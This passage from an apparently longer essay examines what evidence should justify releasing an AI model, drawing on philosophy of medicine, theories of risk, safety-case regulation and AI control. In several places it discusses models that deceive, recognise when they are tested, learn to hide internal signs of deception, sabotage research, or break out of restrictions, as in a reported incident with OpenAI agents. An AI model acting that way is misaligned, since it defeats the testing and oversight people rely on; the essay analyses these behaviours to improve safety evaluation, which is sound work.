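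- A developer who knows why a behaviour arose should be able to remove it by leaving out certain training data. This would be good evidence of understanding, but the developer would have to train the model again, and one training run may already cost nearly as much as any institution can afford.
- Auditing games and predictions of the model's behaviour could also contribute. Hubinger objects to using predictions as the measure, and was careful to deny that understanding a model just means predicting what it will do.

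Critics of the proposal pointed out that experiments can refute a theory but never prove it, and that theories of complex systems often fail outside the data they came from. The first point applies to every science, and an evaluator could still require an explanation to survive serious attempts to refute it. The second is more damaging, because the developer needs predictions about untested inputs. Still, if an evaluator could measure understanding, that would help determine whether the developer knows the model is safe. When a developer can explain why training would not produce a certain disposition, finding that disposition would call for a special explanation.

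At present, people can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. Amodei argues that if developers could see inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically, including those nobody has found, and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though Amodei himself bet on having a reliable scan within five to ten years.

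Blocking every jailbreak is much harder than detecting most problems, because it requires showing that no route to the harmful answer is left. A scan that finds most problems would be like the probe but cover a wider range. A clean result would raise the probability that the model is safe, by an amount that depended on how often the scan missed problems. Its developers would have to measure that rate on models whose faults they already knew. Nanda's doubts about searching a model's internals for deception apply here too.

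When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. They had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected to find millions. Amodei admits that even knowing every concept and circuit would leave a gap between theory and practical use.

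### Correlation and mechanism in medicine

Philosophers of medicine have a similar dispute about how much statistics can establish without knowledge of mechanisms. Evidential Pluralism, which grew out of a 2007 paper by Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, holds that to establish a causal claim, researchers must establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them and can account for the size of the correlation (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026, *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*). A correlation alone might be due to chance, to how researchers chose the patients, or to something else that affects both the supposed cause and the effect.

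Russo and Williamson's historical example is childbed fever, an infection that women can catch after giving birth. Doctors had evidence that handwashing was associated with fewer cases before they had a mechanism to explain it. On Russo and Williamson's reading, doctors could treat the claim that handwashing prevented the disease as established only when they had both. The philosopher Alex Broadbent thinks the claim was established before anyone discovered the mechanism, so doctors already had good enough reason to wash their hands.

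Smoking is a harder case for Evidential Pluralism. In 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, after considering whether a common cause might explain the correlation. Researchers had not yet established how smoke produces tumours. Donald Gillies therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that a mechanism be plausible given what scientists already know. Williamson has defended the stronger requirement, partly by arguing that statistical studies can provide evidence that a mechanism exists, even if they do not reveal its details.

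A plausible mechanism can also mislead. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, which can develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Several drugs suppressed these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, compared the drugs with a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who received the placebo. Patients on the drugs were about 2.4 times as likely to die, even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

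Jeremy Howick uses this case to argue that doctors should prefer statistical evidence from trials to reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that the story leaves out the drug companies. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells his version, in which experts disagreed about the treatment and a leading supporter of the theory behind it warned that only a minority of patients needed it. At a conference organised with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a chairman with industry funding steered the discussion towards approving drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, without evidence that they saved lives. The companies then promoted the impression that experts agreed.

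The trial does not refute Evidential Pluralism, because before CAST nobody had shown that patients who took the drugs lived longer. It shows the danger of relying on a mechanism without evidence of the correlation. People can also apply trial results too broadly. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later applied the result to people with quite different heart conditions, although the trial had enrolled only patients with frequent extra beats who had survived a heart attack within the previous two years.

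Critics also object to mechanistic evidence in general. Miriam Solomon argues that accounts of mechanisms give an illusion of completeness, while hidden mechanisms may interfere at any point. Howick adds that mechanisms can behave paradoxically, and that laboratory findings may not hold elsewhere. Broadbent considers finding a mechanism a good aim for research but "a lousy method" for establishing causes. Sung and Holman point to aducanumab, a drug that the FDA approved largely on mechanistic evidence and that was later abandoned. Others worry that weighing two kinds of evidence takes more judgement than following a simple rule, such as requiring two successful trials, and so gives companies more room to influence the result.

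Jones, Trofimov and colleagues reply that studies of mechanisms use many different methods, so it makes no sense to rank them all as poor evidence. They would assess each study for bias and require reviewers to consider all the relevant ones. Statistical and mechanistic studies tend to have different weaknesses, so each can check the other. A trial can reveal that an unknown mechanism is cancelling the expected benefit, and a study of the mechanism can show that a correlation is not just due to bias. They also want reviewers to call a result established only when they are confident that further research would not overturn it.

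### What carries over to AI models

The closest parallel to suppressing the extra heartbeats in CAST would be a developer training a model until an internal sign of deception disappeared. The developer would still have to find out whether the model deceived people less often or had learned to deceive without producing the sign.

The case for combining evidence also applies to AI models. Internal evidence may help to show whether a model passed its tests only because it recognised them, and a single successful jailbreak can show that a refusal circuit is incomplete. But the two kinds of evidence can check each other only if they miss different things. If researchers test a circuit on the same prompts they use for behavioural tests, both sets of tests can miss the same trigger.

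The worry about judgement and commercial pressure applies to Hubinger's proposal. An outsider can more easily check whether a model passed a fixed set of tests than whether its developer understands it. A company with a model to sell might also present a partial explanation as a complete one.

Unlike doctors, researchers can repeat a run exactly, change any component and record every activation, without risking a patient's health. But human bodies are largely alike, so a mechanism found in some patients usually exists in others. Two language models may do the same task differently, and further training can change how a model does it.

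The most important difference is that Evidential Pluralism is a theory of how to establish that one thing causes another, not that something is absent. It could apply to the claim that safety training causes a model to refuse dangerous requests. But finding the mechanism behind a model's good behaviour does not establish that no mechanism for a certain harm exists anywhere in the model.

CAST also exposed the mistake by counting deaths among patients like those whom doctors were treating. A developer cannot count the catastrophes a model causes before releasing it, and has to use test results instead. The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, whereas being in a trial did not change how the patients' hearts behaved.

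## Whether a release decision needs knowledge or only low risk

A developer may be right to release a model without knowing that it is safe. Airlines fly and doctors prescribe drugs without knowing that nothing will go wrong. Whether low risk is enough for a release depends on how knowledge bears on action. It also depends on what makes a risk low, which philosophers dispute.

### Acting on knowledge and acting on odds

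John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argued in 2008 that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Suppose the woman with a ticket in the ten-million-ticket lottery thinks, before the draw, that her ticket will lose, so she may as well sell it for a penny. This is bad reasoning, although its premise is almost certainly true. The same reasoning is fine once she has read the winning number in the newspaper. Hawthorne and Stanley explain the difference by saying that she knows the premise only in the second case.

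The rival view is that she should weigh how likely each outcome is against how much it matters, and that knowledge makes no further difference. This view explains the ticket case equally well. If the prize is £5 million, the ticket is worth about 50p on average before the draw, so a penny is too little to sell it for. Once the newspaper has printed another number, she could have won only if the newspaper made a mistake, so the ticket is worth far less than a penny.

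An example from the philosopher Jessica Brown suggests that knowledge is sometimes not enough to act on. A surgeon knows that the patient's left kidney is the diseased one, but should still check the notes before removing it. Stanley holds that knowledge requires more evidence when more is at stake, so he could say that the surgeon does not know until she has checked. If he is right, a developer with equally good test records for both might know that a model will handle recipes properly but not that it will refuse requests about nerve gas. Deciding whether the developer knows would then require considering how bad a mistake would be, which brings the knowledge rule closer to the rule that requires only low risk.

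Suppose releasing the example model would bring 1 unit of benefit, and one or more violations of the worst kind would do 100 units of harm. On the rival view, the developer should release the model if the chance of such a violation is below 1%. Suppose she gave a 1% prior probability to a violation rate of zero and spread the rest uniformly over the possible rates. After 100,000 clean tests, she would put the chance of a violation at about 0.1%, so she should release the model. If she had instead given the other 99% to a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs, she would put the chance at about 63%, so she should not. If she gave these two priors equal weight, she would end up at about 62%, because a clean record was almost certain under the second prior but had only a 1% chance under the first.

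Under the knowledge rule, none of these developers may rely on the claim that the deployment will be free of violations, because none of them knows that it will be. But the rule lets people act on what they know about chances. The developer can know that the violation rate is below one in 1,000, which may be enough for a model whose mistakes do little harm. She does not know that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%, because any such figure depends on her prior. The two views therefore disagree mainly about whether she must know that the chance is low or only needs to assign it a low probability.

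A defender of the rival view can also criticise the optimistic developer's prior as unreasonable. But that criticism requires a standard for judging priors, and therefore some evidence about how often models of this kind have rare triggers. Neither view automatically favours delay, since holding a model back has disadvantages too, and a developer can fail to know that a model is safe without knowing that it is dangerous.

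Courts are the best-known example of institutions that refuse to act on odds alone. Chiao (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that there is always some reason to prefer the more accurate method, even if other values sometimes outweigh that reason. Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, the judge defers to a tool that predicts whether the defendant will miss the trial or reoffend, based on age, sex and the alleged crime. In the other, the judge relies on experience and also considers the defendant's demeanour, work and drug use. Both decisions depend on generalisations about other people, but systematic data supports only the tool's generalisations.

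A developer who always preferred explanations to tests, regardless of how well each had worked in the past, would likewise sometimes release the more dangerous of two models. Requiring individualized evidence in court also protects defendants from being punished for what other people did, but nobody suffers that injustice when a developer holds back a model on statistical grounds.

### Three theories of risk

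Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, compare three theories of what makes one outcome riskier than another that is equally bad:

- The probabilistic theory: an outcome is riskier the more probable it is, given the evidence.
- The modal theory, which Duncan Pritchard defends: an outcome is riskier the less the world would have to change for it to happen.
- The normic theory, based on Martin Smith's idea of normality: an outcome is riskier the more normal it would be, given the evidence. An abnormal outcome is one that would need special explanation.

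Pritchard supports the modal theory with a story about two bombs. The first will explode only if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery, which has a probability of one in 14 million. The second will explode only if three strange events all occur: the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the probability of all three is also one in 14 million. He considers the first bomb riskier because a few lottery balls could easily fall in the right way. The first bomb is also riskier on the normic theory, because the three strange events would need a special explanation, unlike the lottery numbers.

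Ebert and colleagues put the story to 105 people in the UK and asked them to imagine living near the bomb. Of these, 55 preferred the second bomb, 17 preferred the first, and 33 had no clear preference. But about 58% said the risk was the same for both bombs, and only about a third agreed with Pritchard that it was higher for the first. Even among the 55 who preferred the second bomb, about 38% said the risks were equal.

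Most people therefore judged risk as the probabilistic theory predicts. Some of the others may not have believed the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 against a ten-goal win similar to the one in the story. If all three events were independent and that unlikely, they would coincide about once in 125 billion attempts, and the second bomb really would be much less likely to explode. A lottery result is also easier to imagine than the Queen speaking Polish, and people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily imagine.

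The modal theory has a more basic problem. No world is closer to the actual world than itself, so the theory counts everything that is true as maximally risky. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos, in an Australian house from the 1970s. If the wall does contain asbestos, the modal risk of asbestos is as high as it can be. Pritchard replies that the driller could still reasonably judge the risk to be low on limited evidence. But low modal risk implies that there is no asbestos, so the driller can reasonably judge the risk to be low only if they can also reasonably judge that the wall contains none.

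The developer has the same difficulty. If the model will in fact commit a violation, the modal risk of one is already at its maximum. So she can call that risk low only if she is in a position to judge that no violation will happen, and she wanted to talk about risk because she could not judge that.

Yang (2021), in *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that people judge a disaster's risk by how close a possibility it is, but denies that they should base their decisions on this. If a disaster is improbable enough, there is no need to make it a more remote possibility as well. If it is too probable, people should choose whatever lowers the probability most. Suppose a disaster has a 70% chance, and three precautions would change this to 50%, 90% or 10%. Nobody would choose the one that raised it to 90%, even if it made the disaster a more remote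 possibility.

The normic theory avoids the asbestos problem, because a claim can be true even if what it describes is abnormal. But it has trouble with a third bomb, which explodes only if six particular numbers come up in a lottery with odds of about a billion to one. Those numbers coming up would need no special explanation either. On the normic theory, this bomb is therefore as risky as the first and riskier than the second, although it is more than 70 times less likely to explode than either. Ebert and colleagues conclude that the normic theory cannot do everything people need from an idea of risk. They suggest that it and the probabilistic theory each capture part of the ordinary idea, but they leave open when to use each.

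### Two equally probable failures

Suppose the developer knows of two ways a release could cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of one in a million over the whole deployment. In the first, a user happens to type a prompt that makes the model behave badly for no evident reason. In the second, a well-understood safeguard fails, such as a filter whose workings engineers have traced step by step.

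On the probabilistic theory, the two risks are equal. On the modal theory, the unlucky prompt is riskier, because a user would only have to choose different words, whereas much more would have to change for the safeguard to break (assuming it is not actually going to). On the normic theory, the unlucky prompt is also riskier, because isolated failures seem to be normal for neural networks, but a broken safeguard would need explaining.

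A mechanistic account could therefore lower the normic risk of a failure without changing its probability. But this would matter little to the people who might be harmed. Over a million such releases, each kind of failure would cause one catastrophe on average, and the abnormal one would do just as much damage. By Yang's reasoning, a developer who could prevent only one of the two, at the same cost, would have no reason to choose one over the other.

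In practice, she would rarely have two equally trustworthy figures. Testing could not show that unlucky prompts are so rare. She might have records of how often similar safeguards had failed, and her understanding of this one would help her judge whether those records applied. That understanding would then matter because it supported a probability, which is useful under any of the three theories.

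### When small risks add up

People often judge a risk by going through the ways something could go wrong. Ebert and colleagues give the example of someone worried about being late for a meeting. Her car is unlikely to break down and a traffic jam is unlikely, so if nothing else could delay her, the risk of being late seems low. They call this checklist reasoning, the inference from "the risk of P is low" and "the risk of Q is low" to "the risk of P or Q is low".

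With a long list, the reasoning can go badly wrong. Suppose a model has 10,000 independent ways to fail, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Each looks negligible by itself, but the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

To keep the total below 1%, the developer would have to get each probability down to about one in a million. The total also depends on how the failures are related. If a common cause made them always happen together, the total would be only one in 10,000. If no two could happen together, at least one failure would be certain.

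Checklist reasoning still works on the modal and normic theories. Any world in which P or Q happens is one in which P happens or one in which Q happens, so the closest such world is either the closest P-world or the closest Q-world. The same is true of the most normal such world. On these theories, the risk of "P or Q" therefore always equals the larger of the two separate risks, and the risk that something on a longer list happens equals the largest risk on that list. A closely related feature lets normic support preserve the conjunction principle in Kyburg's paradox.

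If each of the 10,000 failures required a well-understood safeguard to break, then on the normic theory the risk of at least one failure would be low, because any failure would need special explanation. But at least one failure would still be more likely than not, and a developer deciding whether to release the model could not sensibly ignore that probability.

Ebert and colleagues see some merit in checklist reasoning because established practices seem to rely on it. Some regulators ignore any risk below a fixed threshold, an approach the US Food and Drug Administration may have been the first to use explicitly, in the 1960s. Criminal courts apply the standard of proof separately to each element of a crime. To convict someone of theft, a court may have to find that the defendant took the property, meant to keep it and had no permission. If these elements are independent and each is 90% probable,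 the probability of guilt is only about 73%. Ebert and colleagues accept that such practices may need reform.

Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, reject checklist reasoning altogether. They argue that if small risks never added up, large ones would not either, and a bet that loses on a five or a six would be no riskier than one that loses only on a six. They think people ignore small risks for practical reasons. A law firm deciding whether to accept a client may consider only some of the known risks because checking them all would take too long, but this makes its assessment worse.

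Their own theory combines closeness with the share of possible worlds in which an outcome happens. Suppose there are five possible worlds, whose similarity to the actual world is 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. These figures total 3, so each is divided by 3 to give weights that total 1. An outcome that happens only in the second and fourth worlds has a risk of (0.7 + 0.5)/3, or 0.4. Because the weights are added together, many small risks can combine into a large one.

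| Theory | Unlucky prompt or broken safeguard, equally probable | Does "each risk is low" imply "the combined risk is low"? |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Equally risky | No |
| Modal | The prompt is riskier, if the safeguard will not in fact break | Yes |
| Normic | The prompt is riskier | Yes |
| Hirvelä and Paterson's | The prompt is riskier if it happens in closer worlds and an equal share of them | No |

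Hirvelä and Paterson's theory still measures closeness from the actual world, and a developer does not know which possible world is actual. She would also need a measure of similarity between worlds, which is harder to get than a failure rate. The probabilistic theory remains the most useful of the four for a release decision, provided she has some evidence for the probabilities.

### What laws ask developers to show

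To apply these ideas, laws and company policies have to specify evidence that someone can check. This evidence is often presented in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 governance documents, including laws, guidelines and one vetoed bill. They argue that such documents increasingly presuppose evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and cannot cause a catastrophe beyond some limit.

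They call assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A claim backed by fragile assurance may still be true. A clean test record offered as proof that a model has no hidden objectives is fragile in the second way.

SB-53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, is one of Seth and Sankarapu's main examples. By their account, it requires developers to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. These requirements are closer to managing risk than to proving that a danger is absent. The demand for claims that a danger is absent comes from Seth and Sankarapu's own analysis of what would make such a report meaningful, and they accept that a company can comply with the law even if nobody outside the company can check those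 claims.

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to "correctly interpret" the output. Seth and Sankarapu complain that the Act sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation must be, so a picture of which words a model attended to might satisfy the requirement. They are more positive about Singapore's AI Verify, a testing programme mostly limited to measurable properties, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

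To compare the documents, they define an "audit gap" as the difference between the model access that the accepted evidence assumes and the access that outside evaluators actually have. Their rating of SB-53 does not quite follow this definition. They list tests and documents as the evidence it accepts, but rate its gap as severe because such evidence could not establish the claims. They also checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal texts, so their survey is better as an argument about kinds of evidence than as a guide to the law.

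### Alternatives to proving absence

Critics might answer that better tests and safety cases are enough, as they are in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu agree for claims that break down into measurable parts, but point out that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how AI models fail. Critics might also answer that evaluators mainly need more access. Seth and Sankarapu respond that access to a model's weights does not make the weights understandable.

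A different approach, AI control, avoids the question of what the model is like by using safeguards that should keep the risk low even if the model has harmful aims. This suits the view that a developer should act on probabilities and stakes, because she can accept a model she does not trust if the safeguards are good enough. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only while the safeguards hold, and that legal texts often concern the model itself. They regard the two approaches as complementary. But a developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the harm it will do, and a sound control argument might be enough for that decision, even without a claim that harmful aims are absent.

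The strongest objection, according to the paper, is that mechanistic evidence could be just as fragile as behavioural evidence. A probe can give the same result every time without detecting what its makers think it detects. The paper proposes a voluntary trial in which a developer would have to supply three kinds of evidence for a claim: a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.95, an experiment that disables the components thought to be responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat all three in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, whether or not it favoured the developer.

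These requirements would make internal evidence easier to check, but the trial covers only claims that a verifier can settle using a set of test cases, such as "the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons". That claim is about what the model does in stated circumstances. The trial would not establish that a model has no hidden objectives, which is the kind of claim the paper describes as most fragile. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, nearly all flags could be false if deception were rare. Seth and Sankarapu think the first two kinds of evidence are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that fully testing the components of the largest models in this way is not yet practical. If the trial failed, they would want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

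Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes standards for the research behind such claims. The July paper describes safety as a problem of providing evidence of absence, and argues that more severe and irreversible potential harms require stronger evidence. It does not adopt aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because researchers lack records of how often advanced AI fails catastrophically, and the systems keep changing.

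The paper sets out eight principles, including publishing methods and failures, matching claims to evidence and having a hostile outside team try to reproduce any major safety result. Navaie assessed ten AI alignment papers in a pilot survey of how common such practices already are. None cited an independent check of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Navaie was the only assessor, and the sample was small, so the 95% interval for the share of papers with an independent check runs from zero to 27.8%.

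Navaie says the principles would not certify any system as safe, and no finite set of tests could give complete assurance about a general-purpose model. But Navaie also says researchers should treat any non-zero probability of catastrophe as unacceptable until they have exhaustively analysed and reduced it. As a rule for releases, this would probably block every capable model, since the analysis could never be complete. The principle that evidence should match the severity of the harm is easier to apply, because it lets a developer release a model for limited uses on less evidence than a general release would need.

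### Evidence that would persuade outsiders

Even if internal evidence gave a developer good reason to think a model was dangerous, other people might not act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that strong and costly responses, such as withdrawing a model from use, will require evidence that many people can understand. Suppose a method of reading a model's internals indicates that one of the model's actions would have terrible consequences, but nobody can see how, even after an explanation. The essay predicts that this would not persuade decision-makers, however well theory and experiment supported the method.

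This is a prediction about people, and the essay offers no survey or experiment to support it. OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fit the prediction, since they all concern behaviour, but that may be because companies have far more behavioural evidence than internal evidence. Redwood Research adds that good behavioural evidence may not be enough either. In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had several signs that its agents were breaking out of their restrictions, but the tests continued.

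Despite this, the essay describes several uses for internal methods. They could help researchers find a prompt that makes the model do something plainly terrible, which anyone could then see. The researchers would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because enough searching might make any model look bad. Internal evidence could also support one interpretation of an act, for example by indicating whether a model that sabotaged research did so intentionally. Employees who trusted the evidence could strengthen their own precautions without having to convince anyone else.

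How much evidence people need also depends on what they are asked to do. In the earlier probe example, a flag raised the odds that a response was deceptive from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. The response is still probably honest, but those odds may be enough to block it, since little is lost by blocking a single response. Far more would be lost by withdrawing a product, and few managers would do it at those odds.

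Redwood Research suggests that companies could commit in advance, perhaps by a legally binding contract, to act if a method detected misalignment. People who disagreed about the danger could agree beforehand on which result would require action and what that action would be. They would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept, and a clean result would not show how often the method misses a dangerous model.
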